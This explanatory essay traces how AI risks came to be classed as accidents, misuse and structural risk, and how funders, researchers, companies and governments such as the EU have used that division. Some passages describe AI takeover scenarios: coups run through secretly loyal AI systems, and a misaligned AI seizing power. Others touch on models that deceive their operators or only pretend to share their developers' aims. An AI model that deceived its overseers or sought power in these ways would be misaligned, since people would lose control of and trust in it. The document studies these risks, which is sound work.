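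Much of this was already in print. Bostrom's "whimpers" and Dafoe's 2018 agenda had covered slow losses of what people value. Critch and Krueger described an economy of automated companies in which people have nothing left to trade and cannot bid for what they need to survive. They trace part of this idea to Alan Turing in 1951. They also feared that people who relied on machines would become physically and mentally weaker, and so less able to manage dangerous technology. Kulveit and colleagues say that earlier work had studied AI's influence on such systems in isolation, and their contribution was to generalise the argument.

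*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. An accumulative catastrophe might still end suddenly, as when a bridge that has rusted for years collapses under an ordinary lorry. Someone who investigated only the final event would blame the immediate trigger and overlook the gradual damage that preceded it.

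*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks one such scenario into steps. AI becomes capable enough for widespread use, people lose their jobs to it, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. The paper places much of the prevention late in this sequence, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. An income for everyone, paid out of the profits from AI, would prevent the last step, but a government that no longer depended on its citizens could later cut the payments.

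*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress will be uninterrupted. This assumption matters for setting priorities because a misaligned agent might seize power long before people gradually lose theirs if progress never pauses, while machines may never replace enough workers for the argument to apply if it stalls.

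Another argument, from Karnofsky, is that gradual harms leave time to respond. Aligned assistants would help people use that time better, since they could tell voters and officials where events were heading while people could still intervene. This is probably the best reason to work on alignment first. But a warning does not give anyone leverage, and a country that held back alone might fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and more data. The call for data is sensible because their case so far rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

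### Obedient systems in the hands of a few

A coup normally needs many helpers, and some of them may refuse. Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI systems better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this safeguard. They describe three routes to power:

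- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone builds a hidden allegiance into systems that other people trust. For example, a developer could supply an army with robots that follow lawful orders until he tells them to stop.
- **Exclusive access.** Senior people in an AI project or a government keep the most powerful systems to themselves, and use them to gain more power until they can stage a coup.

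*AI-enabled coups* identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that established democracies are also at risk.

This is a form of misuse, so the division into accidents and misuse always covered it. Bostrom and Dewey had both mentioned versions of it. Davidson and colleagues added a detailed account of how it might happen and who could prevent it.

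Misuse is the most awkward of the neglected dangers for alignment research. Early writers could set dictators aside because nobody knew how to control a superintelligence, but success at alignment would remove that obstacle. A machine that reliably follows its operator's intentions is safer in most hands, but it is also more useful to an operator who intends harm.

One reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* offers a good reply: someone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with the seizure of power, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take power for itself. Alignment research would reduce that danger, and some of its methods might also help prevent coups. For example, an auditor who could find a hidden goal in a system could use that skill whether the goal came from faulty training or from a saboteur.

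However, an audit offers little protection if the auditor works for the plotter. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend dividing control. AI projects should enforce rules against misuse and share their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments should buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. Sharing adds risk, because each additional party with access could misuse the system or let someone steal it. A laboratory worried only about terrorists might restrict its best model to a few trusted people, but someone worried about coups would want to avoid that arrangement.

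### Present-day harm and failing organisations

The remaining criticism is that researchers who worried about future agents paid too little attention to the systems people already used. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe made this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, first presented at a workshop in 2020. They looked for real cases of three problems that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a cleaning robot.

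The focus on accidents left out the danger that people would rely too much on a machine they could override. In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the white side of a truck that it had failed to distinguish from the sky. Safety researchers had studied "safe interruptibility", which means that a person can stop a machine when it goes wrong. The Tesla had this property, since its driver could override Autopilot at any time. But he had relied on it too much, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's monitoring of his steering-wheel use did not keep him engaged.

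Raji and Dobbe use the Uber crash to make a similar point. Uber's managers could check on the test operators but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe call the company's safety culture the official cause, but the NTSB listed it only as a contributing factor. The crash still supports their view that a safety feature does little good if the organisation neglects it.

A third case concerns oversight of a system whose performance is hard to check. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to recommend treatments. Privacy laws kept its developers from getting patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. According to Raji and Dobbe, its advice was often too general to help doctors, and the system adapted badly to new discoveries. Their example is a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 on results from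 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The drug illustrates the weakness but cannot explain why the project ended, because the hospital had broken with IBM by 2017.

Raji and Dobbe also question the assumption that designers mean well. Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident leaves out harm that the designer accepts because it falls on someone else. When Netflix ran a contest to improve its film recommendations, it gained accuracy by sacrificing customers' privacy, and a group of customers sued. Raji and Dobbe suspect that the company would have been less willing to compromise without the unusually strong protection that American law gives video records. They also mention the poorly paid workers who label data for AI systems, sometimes including disturbing images.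 These workers can suffer even if the finished system never makes a mistake.

A few cases show that a system can be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its designer wants and still harm people whom nobody consulted. Because the cases are few and were chosen because they fit the categories, they cannot be used to estimate how often organisations are to blame.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. Major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which Lazar and Nelson described as addressing harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson wanted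 a "sociotechnical" approach, which Lazar's research group explains as considering AI's risks within the wider social systems that AI is part of. For a hiring program, this would mean studying the employer, the applicants and the law as well as the software.

The complaint was partly about what the word "safety" should mean. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins with the idea that any project to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. It notes that this is in tension with how safety researchers tend to describe their goal, which is in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. Someone who studies racist hiring software works on AI safety by the broad definition, but may see money and attention for "safety" go elsewhere when the word is used more narrowly.

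One defence of the narrower usage is that researchers, courts and regulators were already dealing with present-day harms, however imperfectly, while hardly anyone was working on misaligned superintelligence in 2015, and a small field can reasonably specialise. Another is that an existential catastrophe would be far worse than a bad recommendation from Watson, and nobody could learn from it afterwards.

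But the division of labour works only if the two subjects are separate, and in some ways they overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that less powerful systems, including existing ones, belong in the discussion of existential risk. Research on how organisations fail is also useful, even to someone who cares only about extinction. A laboratory that invents a good method of controlling a dangerous agent will depend on its staff to use it every day, under pressure, perhaps for years without incident, and Uber's managers failed at a much easier job.

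### What researchers believed in 2020

How far did people in the field still think that a misaligned agent was the main danger? In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible:

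- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals cost humanity some of its influence, as in the first part of Christiano's post.
- Many influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically, as in the second part.
- Developments in AI lead to a war between people that would not otherwise have been so disastrous.
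- Someone misuses AI on purpose, outside such a war.

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios, and 20 per cent for a sixth option, "other scenarios". The three scenarios about misaligned systems had a median total of 50 per cent. This is more than the sum of their separate medians, which can happen when different people favour different scenarios. Misaligned systems were still the largest concern, but the scenario that had been studied by far the most did not stand out from the rest. About 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that some of them may have done so because they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

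The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave "Superintelligence" 5 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. Every scenario got 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent, while 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

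The survey has several weaknesses. Its respondents already worked on AI risk, many at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, so it cannot represent AI researchers in general. The scenarios overlap, since a misaligned system could start a war. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents not to give estimates for scenarios they had considered for less than an hour, which may have left out doubts about the less familiar ones. A comment on the authors' behalf advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

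The answers also don't translate directly into a research plan. When a reader tried to use them to compare fields, Clarke replied that fields and scenarios do not match one to one, because better cooperation could make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. In 2022 he directed another reader to surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2022. Those surveys covered a broader population and asked about the overall chance of very bad outcomes, but they asked about scenarios in less detail.

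The answers about "other scenarios" come closest to revealing dangers that nobody had described. Some respondents explained what they had in mind, and most of their scenarios had never appeared in a public write-up. At least a few were variations on the survey's five scenarios, so the 20 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much the field had missed entirely. Clarke and colleagues published only a shortened version of the results, and anyone who wanted the full version had to request it and give a reason.

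## How did the three categories affect what funders and researchers chose to study?

In September 2020, Dafoe published his essay on how people worried about AI should divide their efforts. He used categories of risk to argue for working on many dangers at once, whereas Karnofsky had used them in 2016 to explain why Open Philanthropy would start with accidents. Dafoe thought nobody knew enough about the future of AI to concentrate on one danger, so he recommended "a broad and diverse portfolio" of research, policy work and training.

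Research became broader, but the categories played only a limited part. The largest funder used them to describe dangers but divided its budget by type of work. Its spending grew mainly because language models improved and researchers found more they could usefully test. The categories had a clearer effect on a few smaller institutions.

### Three views of what AI will be like

Dafoe begins with three views of advanced AI. In the superintelligence view, one or a few agents become far more capable than everyone else. In the AI ecology view, there are many different systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies. Hanson, for example, has described a world in which machine workers displace people economically without a superintelligence ever taking over. The engineer Eric Drexler expects developers to build many narrow services, each better than people at one job, and thinks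 this would be easier to do safely.

The third view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even ordinary AI could reduce workers' share of income, make repression cheaper or weaken nuclear deterrence. Dafoe considers this view the closest to what most economists and policy analysts think.

Funders should spend money differently depending on which view they hold. A funder who expects a superintelligence to emerge soon, through rapid self-improvement, should concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it, and help them with safety expertise, organisation and culture. In the other two views, the danger may be just as great, but the danger and the opportunities to reduce it are spread over many more scenarios. Existing governments, markets and armies are also more likely to determine the outcome, so a funder needs people who understand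 them.

To judge whether AI makes nuclear war more likely, for example, researchers have to understand deterrence, the command of nuclear forces, satellite imagery, undersea sensors and how quickly autonomous weapons could escalate a fight. A doctorate in machine learning covers almost none of these subjects.

Dafoe says that people who hold the superintelligence view mostly think in terms of accidents and misuse, while the other two views draw attention to structural risks. The match is loose, because a race between two laboratories to build a superintelligence is also a structural problem. He doesn't ask readers to choose one view. Even someone who fears only superintelligence needs to know what sort of economy and international politics it would arrive in.

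### Why breadth makes priorities harder

Uncertainty alone does not justify a broad portfolio. Suppose a funder can employ 100 researchers and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the first view is right, 30 per cent for the second and 20 per cent for the third. The stakes are equal, and research helps only if it addresses the correct view. If each extra researcher on a problem adds as much as the one before, all 100 should work on the most likely view.

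Spreading researchers across problems makes sense when the first few on a problem achieve more than later ones. Suppose the value of work on a problem grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The expected gain from one more researcher is then roughly proportional to *p*/*x*, where *p* is the probability that the view is correct and *x* is the number of people already working on the problem. The best division makes this ratio equal for every problem, which here means 50, 30 and 20 researchers.

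Dafoe gives no formula of this kind and no percentages, but he admits that breadth makes it harder to set priorities. A funder who gives every subject some weight can't ignore any of them, and has to compare subjects as different as antitrust law and nuclear command systems.

The subjects also affect one another. Progress in managing competition between developers can reduce the burden on safety research, and a technical method for checking what other countries' AI systems are doing could make a treaty possible. A funder that judged each project separately would miss both effects.

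One reader of the essay doubted that the same field should cover both a secret government project to build superintelligence and the effect of ordinary AI on inequality. Another replied that people could wait to specialise until they knew which problems were most pressing. That is reasonable advice for a young field, but funders still have to decide whom to hire first.

Dafoe responds to this difficulty by recommending investment in people more than in finished answers. He guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than what researchers write, such as their expertise, contacts and credibility.

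Dafoe supports this argument with the history of the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the need for international control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, none of which a plan written in 1913 could have covered. If Dafoe is right, counting publications in each category will measure only part of what a portfolio has achieved.

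### A think tank that came before the theory

An older statement of aims by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, lists risks from misuse, accidents and harmful effects on society. It says the organisation wants to support technical research to reduce accidents, and strategy and policy work to prepare society for major advances in AI. This division of funding matches the categories, with technical research directed at accidents and policy work covering the other two risks.

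This is some evidence that the categories guided spending, especially because Karnofsky had ranked the dangers before most of the money was given out. But the shortage of trained strategists that Dewey described in 2017 is a simpler explanation for dividing the work this way.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, at first looks like an institution built to study structural risk. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists $55 million over five years under potential risks from advanced AI. By May 2025 Coefficient Giving counted more than 320 grants in this area, worth over $450 million, so this one grant made up about an eighth of the total.

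But the funder awarded the grant in January 2019, before Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their article on structural risk on 11 February, so the article cannot have caused the grant. They might have discussed the idea with the funder earlier, although the shortage of strategists alone would have been a reason to start a think tank.

CSET's work spans more than one category. Its purpose is to analyse policy where security and emerging technology meet, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, which records a further $38.9 million. Arnold and Toner wrote their brief on AI accidents at CSET. Its programme on AI and cybersecurity was to study attack and defence and also introduce "the idea of accident risk in cyber operations", according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, the record of a $2 million grant in November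 2019.

CSET's founders chose security officials as their audience, and these officials need to know about all three kinds of danger. The think tank grew quickly. When new agreements raised its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million, it said it had more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports. Counting all of this money as spending on structural risk would exaggerate how far the idea had spread.

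It is also risky to infer researchers' motives from what they study. *Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post, says that relatively few people working on AI governance shared the funder's focus on transformative AI, but that some of the others' work had probably improved the odds of a good outcome. Much of what now looks like research on structural risk may come from people who had never heard the term.

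### How the largest funder divides its money now

Coefficient Giving's decisions shape much of the field. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts the organisation's spending on AI safety in 2025 at about $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the total for all the funders the digest lists. Many of the sums are best guesses, though, and some money appears twice.

In October 2025 the funder renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says that many experts fear misuse, accidents, loss of control or drastic societal change. Loss of control, which the older division counted among the accidents, now has its own name. The list of what the programme will support looks quite different:

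- technical research to make advanced AI more trustworthy, robust, controllable and aligned
- governance and policy work
- capacity building, which means training people and strengthening organisations

None of these headings corresponds to a category of risk. Technical research can stop a system from pursuing the wrong goal or from helping a terrorist, and a law can require tests for both. The programme's earlier calls for proposals were not divided by category of risk either. In 2025, Coefficient Giving described a technical call covering 21 research areas and a governance call covering six, including law, international governance and the policies of leading AI companies.

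A probable reason is that grantmakers have to judge proposals. A machine learning expert can compare two ways of testing a model, whether the danger comes from a criminal or a misaligned agent, but would struggle to compare either with a draft treaty. Smaller funders divide their grants in a similar way. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces grants in technical safety and in governance, including how to govern a world that already has AGI.

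The structural perspective does appear in the renaming announcement, as a reason for giving. Coefficient Giving argues that competition encourages developers to underinvest in safety, that markets neglect protection against catastrophe because it benefits everyone, and that governments have been slow to respond. These are the kind of claims about incentives and institutions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to consider. Coefficient Giving uses them to support spending more on AI safety generally, including technical research to prevent accidents.

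In 2026 another part of Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on AI and the health and wellbeing of people in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), a notice of the same call, includes as an example a programme to help emerging economies withstand disruption to their labour markets, a harm that is structural by most definitions.

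Karnofsky had put automation aside in 2016, partly because other people were already working on it. A decade later his organisation was willing to fund work on automation, but as a global poverty issue. The sum for this work is at most 3 per cent of the more than $1 billion that the organisation expected to commit in 2026 to technical safety, security and building the field. Other grants also touch on the economy, so this figure does not cover all its spending on structural harm.

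### Where the money went from 2024 to 2026

Three sets of figures show how fast the spending grew. The sums for technical research come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the others come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published around September 2026.

| Year | Technical AI safety research | Technical safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
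|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | no figure | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million so far |

If the first column is part of the second, technical research rose from about 27 per cent of the second column's total in 2024 to about 45 per cent in 2025. No column covers governance alone, so any change in policy work's share cannot be calculated from these figures. They do show that the field was not simply moving from technical work on accidents towards social science on structural risk.

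Biosecurity is the closest the table comes to a budget for misuse, since people fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Spending on biosecurity and on AI both more than doubled in 2025. For every dollar of AI spending in the second column, the funder spent about 18 cents on biosecurity in 2024 and 19 cents in 2025.

The comparison with misuse is also imperfect, because grants for defenses against pandemics reduce the damage from misuse of AI without anyone having to study AI. The biosecurity team's plan against engineered pandemics consists of protective equipment, safer buildings, systems that detect any pathogen, and rapid medical treatments. A good respirator protects its wearer whether the virus came from a terrorist who used AI, a laboratory leak or a bat.

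In his 2026 letter, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, attributes the growth in technical research mainly to more capable AI, which had made it easier to test ideas about safety by experiment. He says the work had previously lacked useful lines of research, but a shortage of money and trained people was now holding it back.

In that letter, published in March, he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. Within about six months, Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple it, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It says it hurried because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and because it expected a wave of new donors and wanted to prepare organisations for them.

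These explanations come from the funder, which has an interest in presenting its decisions as timely, but they fit the dates. The terms accident, misuse and structural risk had been available for years, so they cannot explain why spending jumped in 2025 and 2026.

### Testing models for misuse

The technical team also changed what it funded. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says that the team spent roughly $25 million, about half of its 2024 spending, on better tests of what AI agents can do. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to find out whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic.

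*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count posted in October 2024, found an even larger share. The analysis, which took a few hours, sorted the grants in Open Philanthropy's public database by topic. Technical safety grants for 2024 came to $28 million at that point, and 68 per cent of this, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. Spending on every other kind of technical work had fallen by about 80 per cent since 2022.

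The count is rough. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* usually classifies a grant by its name alone and warns that there are "definitely errors". The count also stops before the end of the year, and Berger says the database generally leaves out money from other donors whom the organisation advises. But evaluation had become the largest item in both his figures and the outside count.

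These tests are useful for studying both misuse and misalignment. If a model can break into a company's network, a criminal could use it to do so, and a misaligned agent might do the same for its own purposes. But the governments and companies in Berger's account were testing how far a model could help someone with an attack, which is a question about misuse. A budget once meant for reducing accidents was now paying for research on misuse, without the team or the budget needing a new name.

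More capable language models are the most likely cause, because testing whether an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack is of little use until agents can at least attempt one. Fear of biological weapons probably added to the demand. In March 2025, Berger wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had said in the past month that their models were approaching the companies' own risk thresholds for helping with such weapons.

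Governments encouraged the same shift by becoming customers. One group that Berger mentions recruited software engineers to design tests for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. Legislation provided less encouragement, as California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, and Congress passed no significant AI safety law in 2024. Berger called policy progress disappointing, while technical research was becoming more fruitful.

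He also gives two less flattering reasons for the spending pattern. The organisation had trouble hiring senior technical staff, and a funder can neglect an area simply because nobody is available to run it. Its earlier technical grants had also been disappointing, so it was slow to notice that better models had made such research more valuable. In hindsight, he thought it had spent too slowly.

The biggest recent grants were again for work on the original worry, misaligned AI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. That grant is larger than the funder's total spending on technical safety research in 2025. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies models that only pretend to share their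 developers' aims and methods for controlling untrusted models.

The supply of trained researchers helps explain this persistence. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme whose full name begins with "ML Alignment". Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each of around 100, and reported that more than 80 per cent of its former fellows worked full-time on AI safety and security. Early alignment grants had paid to train many of the people who could now use much larger grants, so technical research extended the lead it already had in 2017.

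### Britain's two research programmes

The AI Security Institute has funded outside research through two programmes that seem to match different categories. The Alignment Project, announced in July 2025 with about £15 million, pays for research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions. The Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024 with £4 million for a first round, pay for research on protecting the society in which people use AI.

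"Systemic" here refers to things many people rely on, such as hospitals, banks and the power supply. It does not mean the harm must come from incentives. The government's examples included deepfakes and cyberattacks, which are misuse, and AI systems that fail unexpectedly in finance, which would be accidents. The two programmes differ in where researchers try to intervene, with one trying to improve the AI and the other trying to make everything around it more resilient.

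This division is more practical for a government than one based on intent. A bank that can keep operating after a cyberattack might also cope with a faulty trading program, and its customers would not care much which had happened. But neither improving a model nor strengthening a bank would do much about a race between AI companies.

### Institutions that the categories helped to shape

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a stronger example of influence than CSET. It began in 2021 with $15 million from a Swiss charity now called Macroscopic Ventures, and funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with one another. Dafoe led the research agenda it drew on and was one of its first trustees. Research on cooperation belongs to the ecology view in his essay, because it would be unnecessary in a world with only one powerful agent.

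The same person therefore argued for a wider portfolio and helped to fill part of it. But computer scientists had studied interactions between artificial agents for decades, and Dafoe's agenda gave some of that work a new purpose. Macroscopic is still interested in the subject. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Macroscopic's priorities in AI safety are preventing misuse, cooperation between advanced systems, and the welfare of AI systems. One of the three categories, misuse, does therefore appear in a funder's own list of priorities. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026.

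Finer distinctions have been more useful to researchers than the broad ones. Forethought, a research institute, took up the work on AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues, which separated open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* lists plans to promote technical research on detecting secret loyalties and to work with companies on protecting their systems against such tampering. An engineer can look for a hidden allegiance in a model that an army trusts, whereas "misuse" is too broad a category to guide the search.

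Davidson left Open Philanthropy in 2025, along with two other senior researchers on AI strategy. Berger was sorry to lose them, but saw it as a good sign that people could now do such work elsewhere. He also said there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a plan for spending money.

His colleagues' way of closing that gap relies little on any general classification. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, the funder says it increasingly looks for a critical gap, finds someone to found an organisation to fill it, and helps that person start quickly. Its examples include a credible scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors and technology for verifying agreements. Verification technology would help with a structural problem, because rivals are more willing to slow down if each can check that the others have done so, but a grantmaker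 could see the need for it without having read about structural risk.

### What students and researchers learn

The categories may have spread more through teaching than through funding. Hendrycks opened a 2024 textbook on AI safety with his four types of catastrophic risk, which had developed out of the older three. A student who starts there will read about competition between companies and failures inside organisations before choosing a speciality. A newcomer who started with Bostrom's book in 2015 would have read mostly about a misaligned superintelligence.

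Including a classification in a textbook shows that teachers find it helpful for introducing the subject. It is much weaker evidence about what their students go on to study, which also depends on jobs, supervisors and grants.

Researchers have also organised the field in other ways. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts research by its purpose: understanding the problem, identifying who could act and how, or proposing a policy. Accident, misuse and structural risk are not among its main headings. The review is deliberately broad, but it estimates that it covers at best about 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions, partly because so much is unpublished. Someone deciding what to write next could use it to find, for example, that researchers had produced more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.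 Sorting research into the three categories could not have revealed that shortage, because it occurs in all of them.

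## How do AI companies and governments use the categories now?

Recent documents from AI companies and governments still divide the dangers of AI into something like accident, misuse and structural risk, though few use those words. Most of the tests, thresholds and duties in them apply to misuse and to the loss of control over an AI system. For structural harms, the documents more often give only a definition and a few examples. The race between developers hardly appears in their lists of dangers, and in 2026 companies, their employees and the White House dealt with it separately.

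### How four documents divide the risks

By 2023 the division was familiar in both companies and government. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* warned of "misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, written before the AI Safety Summit that November, gives a very similar list: misuse, loss of control and societal harms.

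Four later documents allow a closer comparison. The first is the 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and the second is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from the same year. The third, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), summarises the research for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The fourth is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute online copy) covers only the most capable models.

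| Document | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk | Tests, thresholds or duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks | Capability tests and thresholds for misuse; training, monitoring and access limits for misalignment |
| OpenAI | Human misuse | Misaligned AI | Societal disruption | Tests before release; none named for disruption |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions, including loss of control | Systemic risks: jobs and human autonomy | None, because it makes no policy recommendations |
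| EU Code | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Loss of control | Nothing on the compulsory list; concentration of power is an example to consider | Measurable thresholds for the four compulsory risks |

The EU Code does not use the three categories, so its row is an interpretation. For example, its entry on weapons covers both attacks and accidents with dangerous materials.

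The other rows also group together some definitions that differ. OpenAI counts any use that violates "laws and democratic values" as misuse, including censorship and surveillance. This is closer to Dafoe's ethical definition than to DeepMind's, which depends on what the developer intended. OpenAI also defines misalignment broadly, including cases where an assistant's actions have unintended bad side effects. Shah and colleagues would often class such cases as mistakes.

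"Systemic" has two meanings. In the Safety Report, systemic risks are broad social harms from widespread use of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In EU law, a systemic risk is a large-scale risk that comes specifically from the most advanced general-purpose models. A terrorist using such a model to make a biological weapon would be a systemic risk under EU law but malicious use in the Safety Report. Both meanings differ from "structural" because they describe how far a harm spreads, not whether anyone intended it or could have stopped it alone.

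### Which risks have consequences for a developer

The EU Code attaches more detailed duties to particular risks than the other three documents do. A company that signs it must always assess the four risks in the table. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must allow a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is too high, the company may not continue developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

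The Code's requirements for structural harms are weaker. Signatories must list other risks that might be systemic in the EU's sense, and the Code's many examples include concentration of power and risks to economic security and democratic processes. Each company decides for itself whether its model poses such a risk. If it finds one, it must set criteria for accepting the risk, though it may use something other than capability tiers. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so job losses from cheap, ordinary models would probably fall outside the Code.

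According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also had infringements of fundamental rights on the compulsory list, and the drafters went back and forth over what to count as a systemic risk.

Some ideas about structural risk remain elsewhere in the chapter. The possible sources of risk that companies should consider include collusion or conflict between AI systems, and the balance between attack and defence. Signatories also promise a healthy risk culture, which Uber lacked.

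Signing the Code is voluntary, and even following it fully does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's obligations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties on systemic risk. They warned that the Act's threshold, a training run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the European Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced ones.

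OpenAI describes how it tests models before release in its Preparedness Framework. Its 2025 statement gives two examples of problems to catch early: a model that helps malicious users and a model that deceives its operator. In September 2026 the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI now also has a formal framework for investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, which its *Research and releases* lists with six initial reports.

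The statement has no comparable procedure for societal disruption. OpenAI says societies will have to decide democratically which disruptive effects to accept, and that many solutions will need "complex coordination and shared responsibility". This fairly describes most structural problems, and few people would want a company to settle them alone. But a developer could measure some of its own contribution to the disruption, for instance by tracking which jobs its customers stop filling.

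In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI as assuming that AI will remain a tool and will disturb society much as earlier technologies did. He considers this reasonable for the present but nonsense as a long-term outlook, because a sufficiently capable AI might not stay a tool. OpenAI's statement does compare AI's disruptive effects with those of "any new technology", but it adds that failures in each of its three categories could be as bad as an irrecoverable loss of human thriving.

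The Safety Report is not binding, but it shows which subjects its writers thought policymakers needed explained. The chapter on malicious use is 26 pages long, the one on malfunctions 13 and the one on systemic risks 12. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out subjects the 2025 edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and the environment. Systemic risk now has two sections, one on the labour market and one on human autonomy. War between states and competition between developers have no section of their own among the risks.

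In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which matches responses to risks more explicitly. One of its five headings is "Social Cognition and Structural Risks". The writing group, most of whom work at Chinese institutions, says these risks build up slowly in areas such as employment and education, and recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities, and set thresholds, before they release a model.

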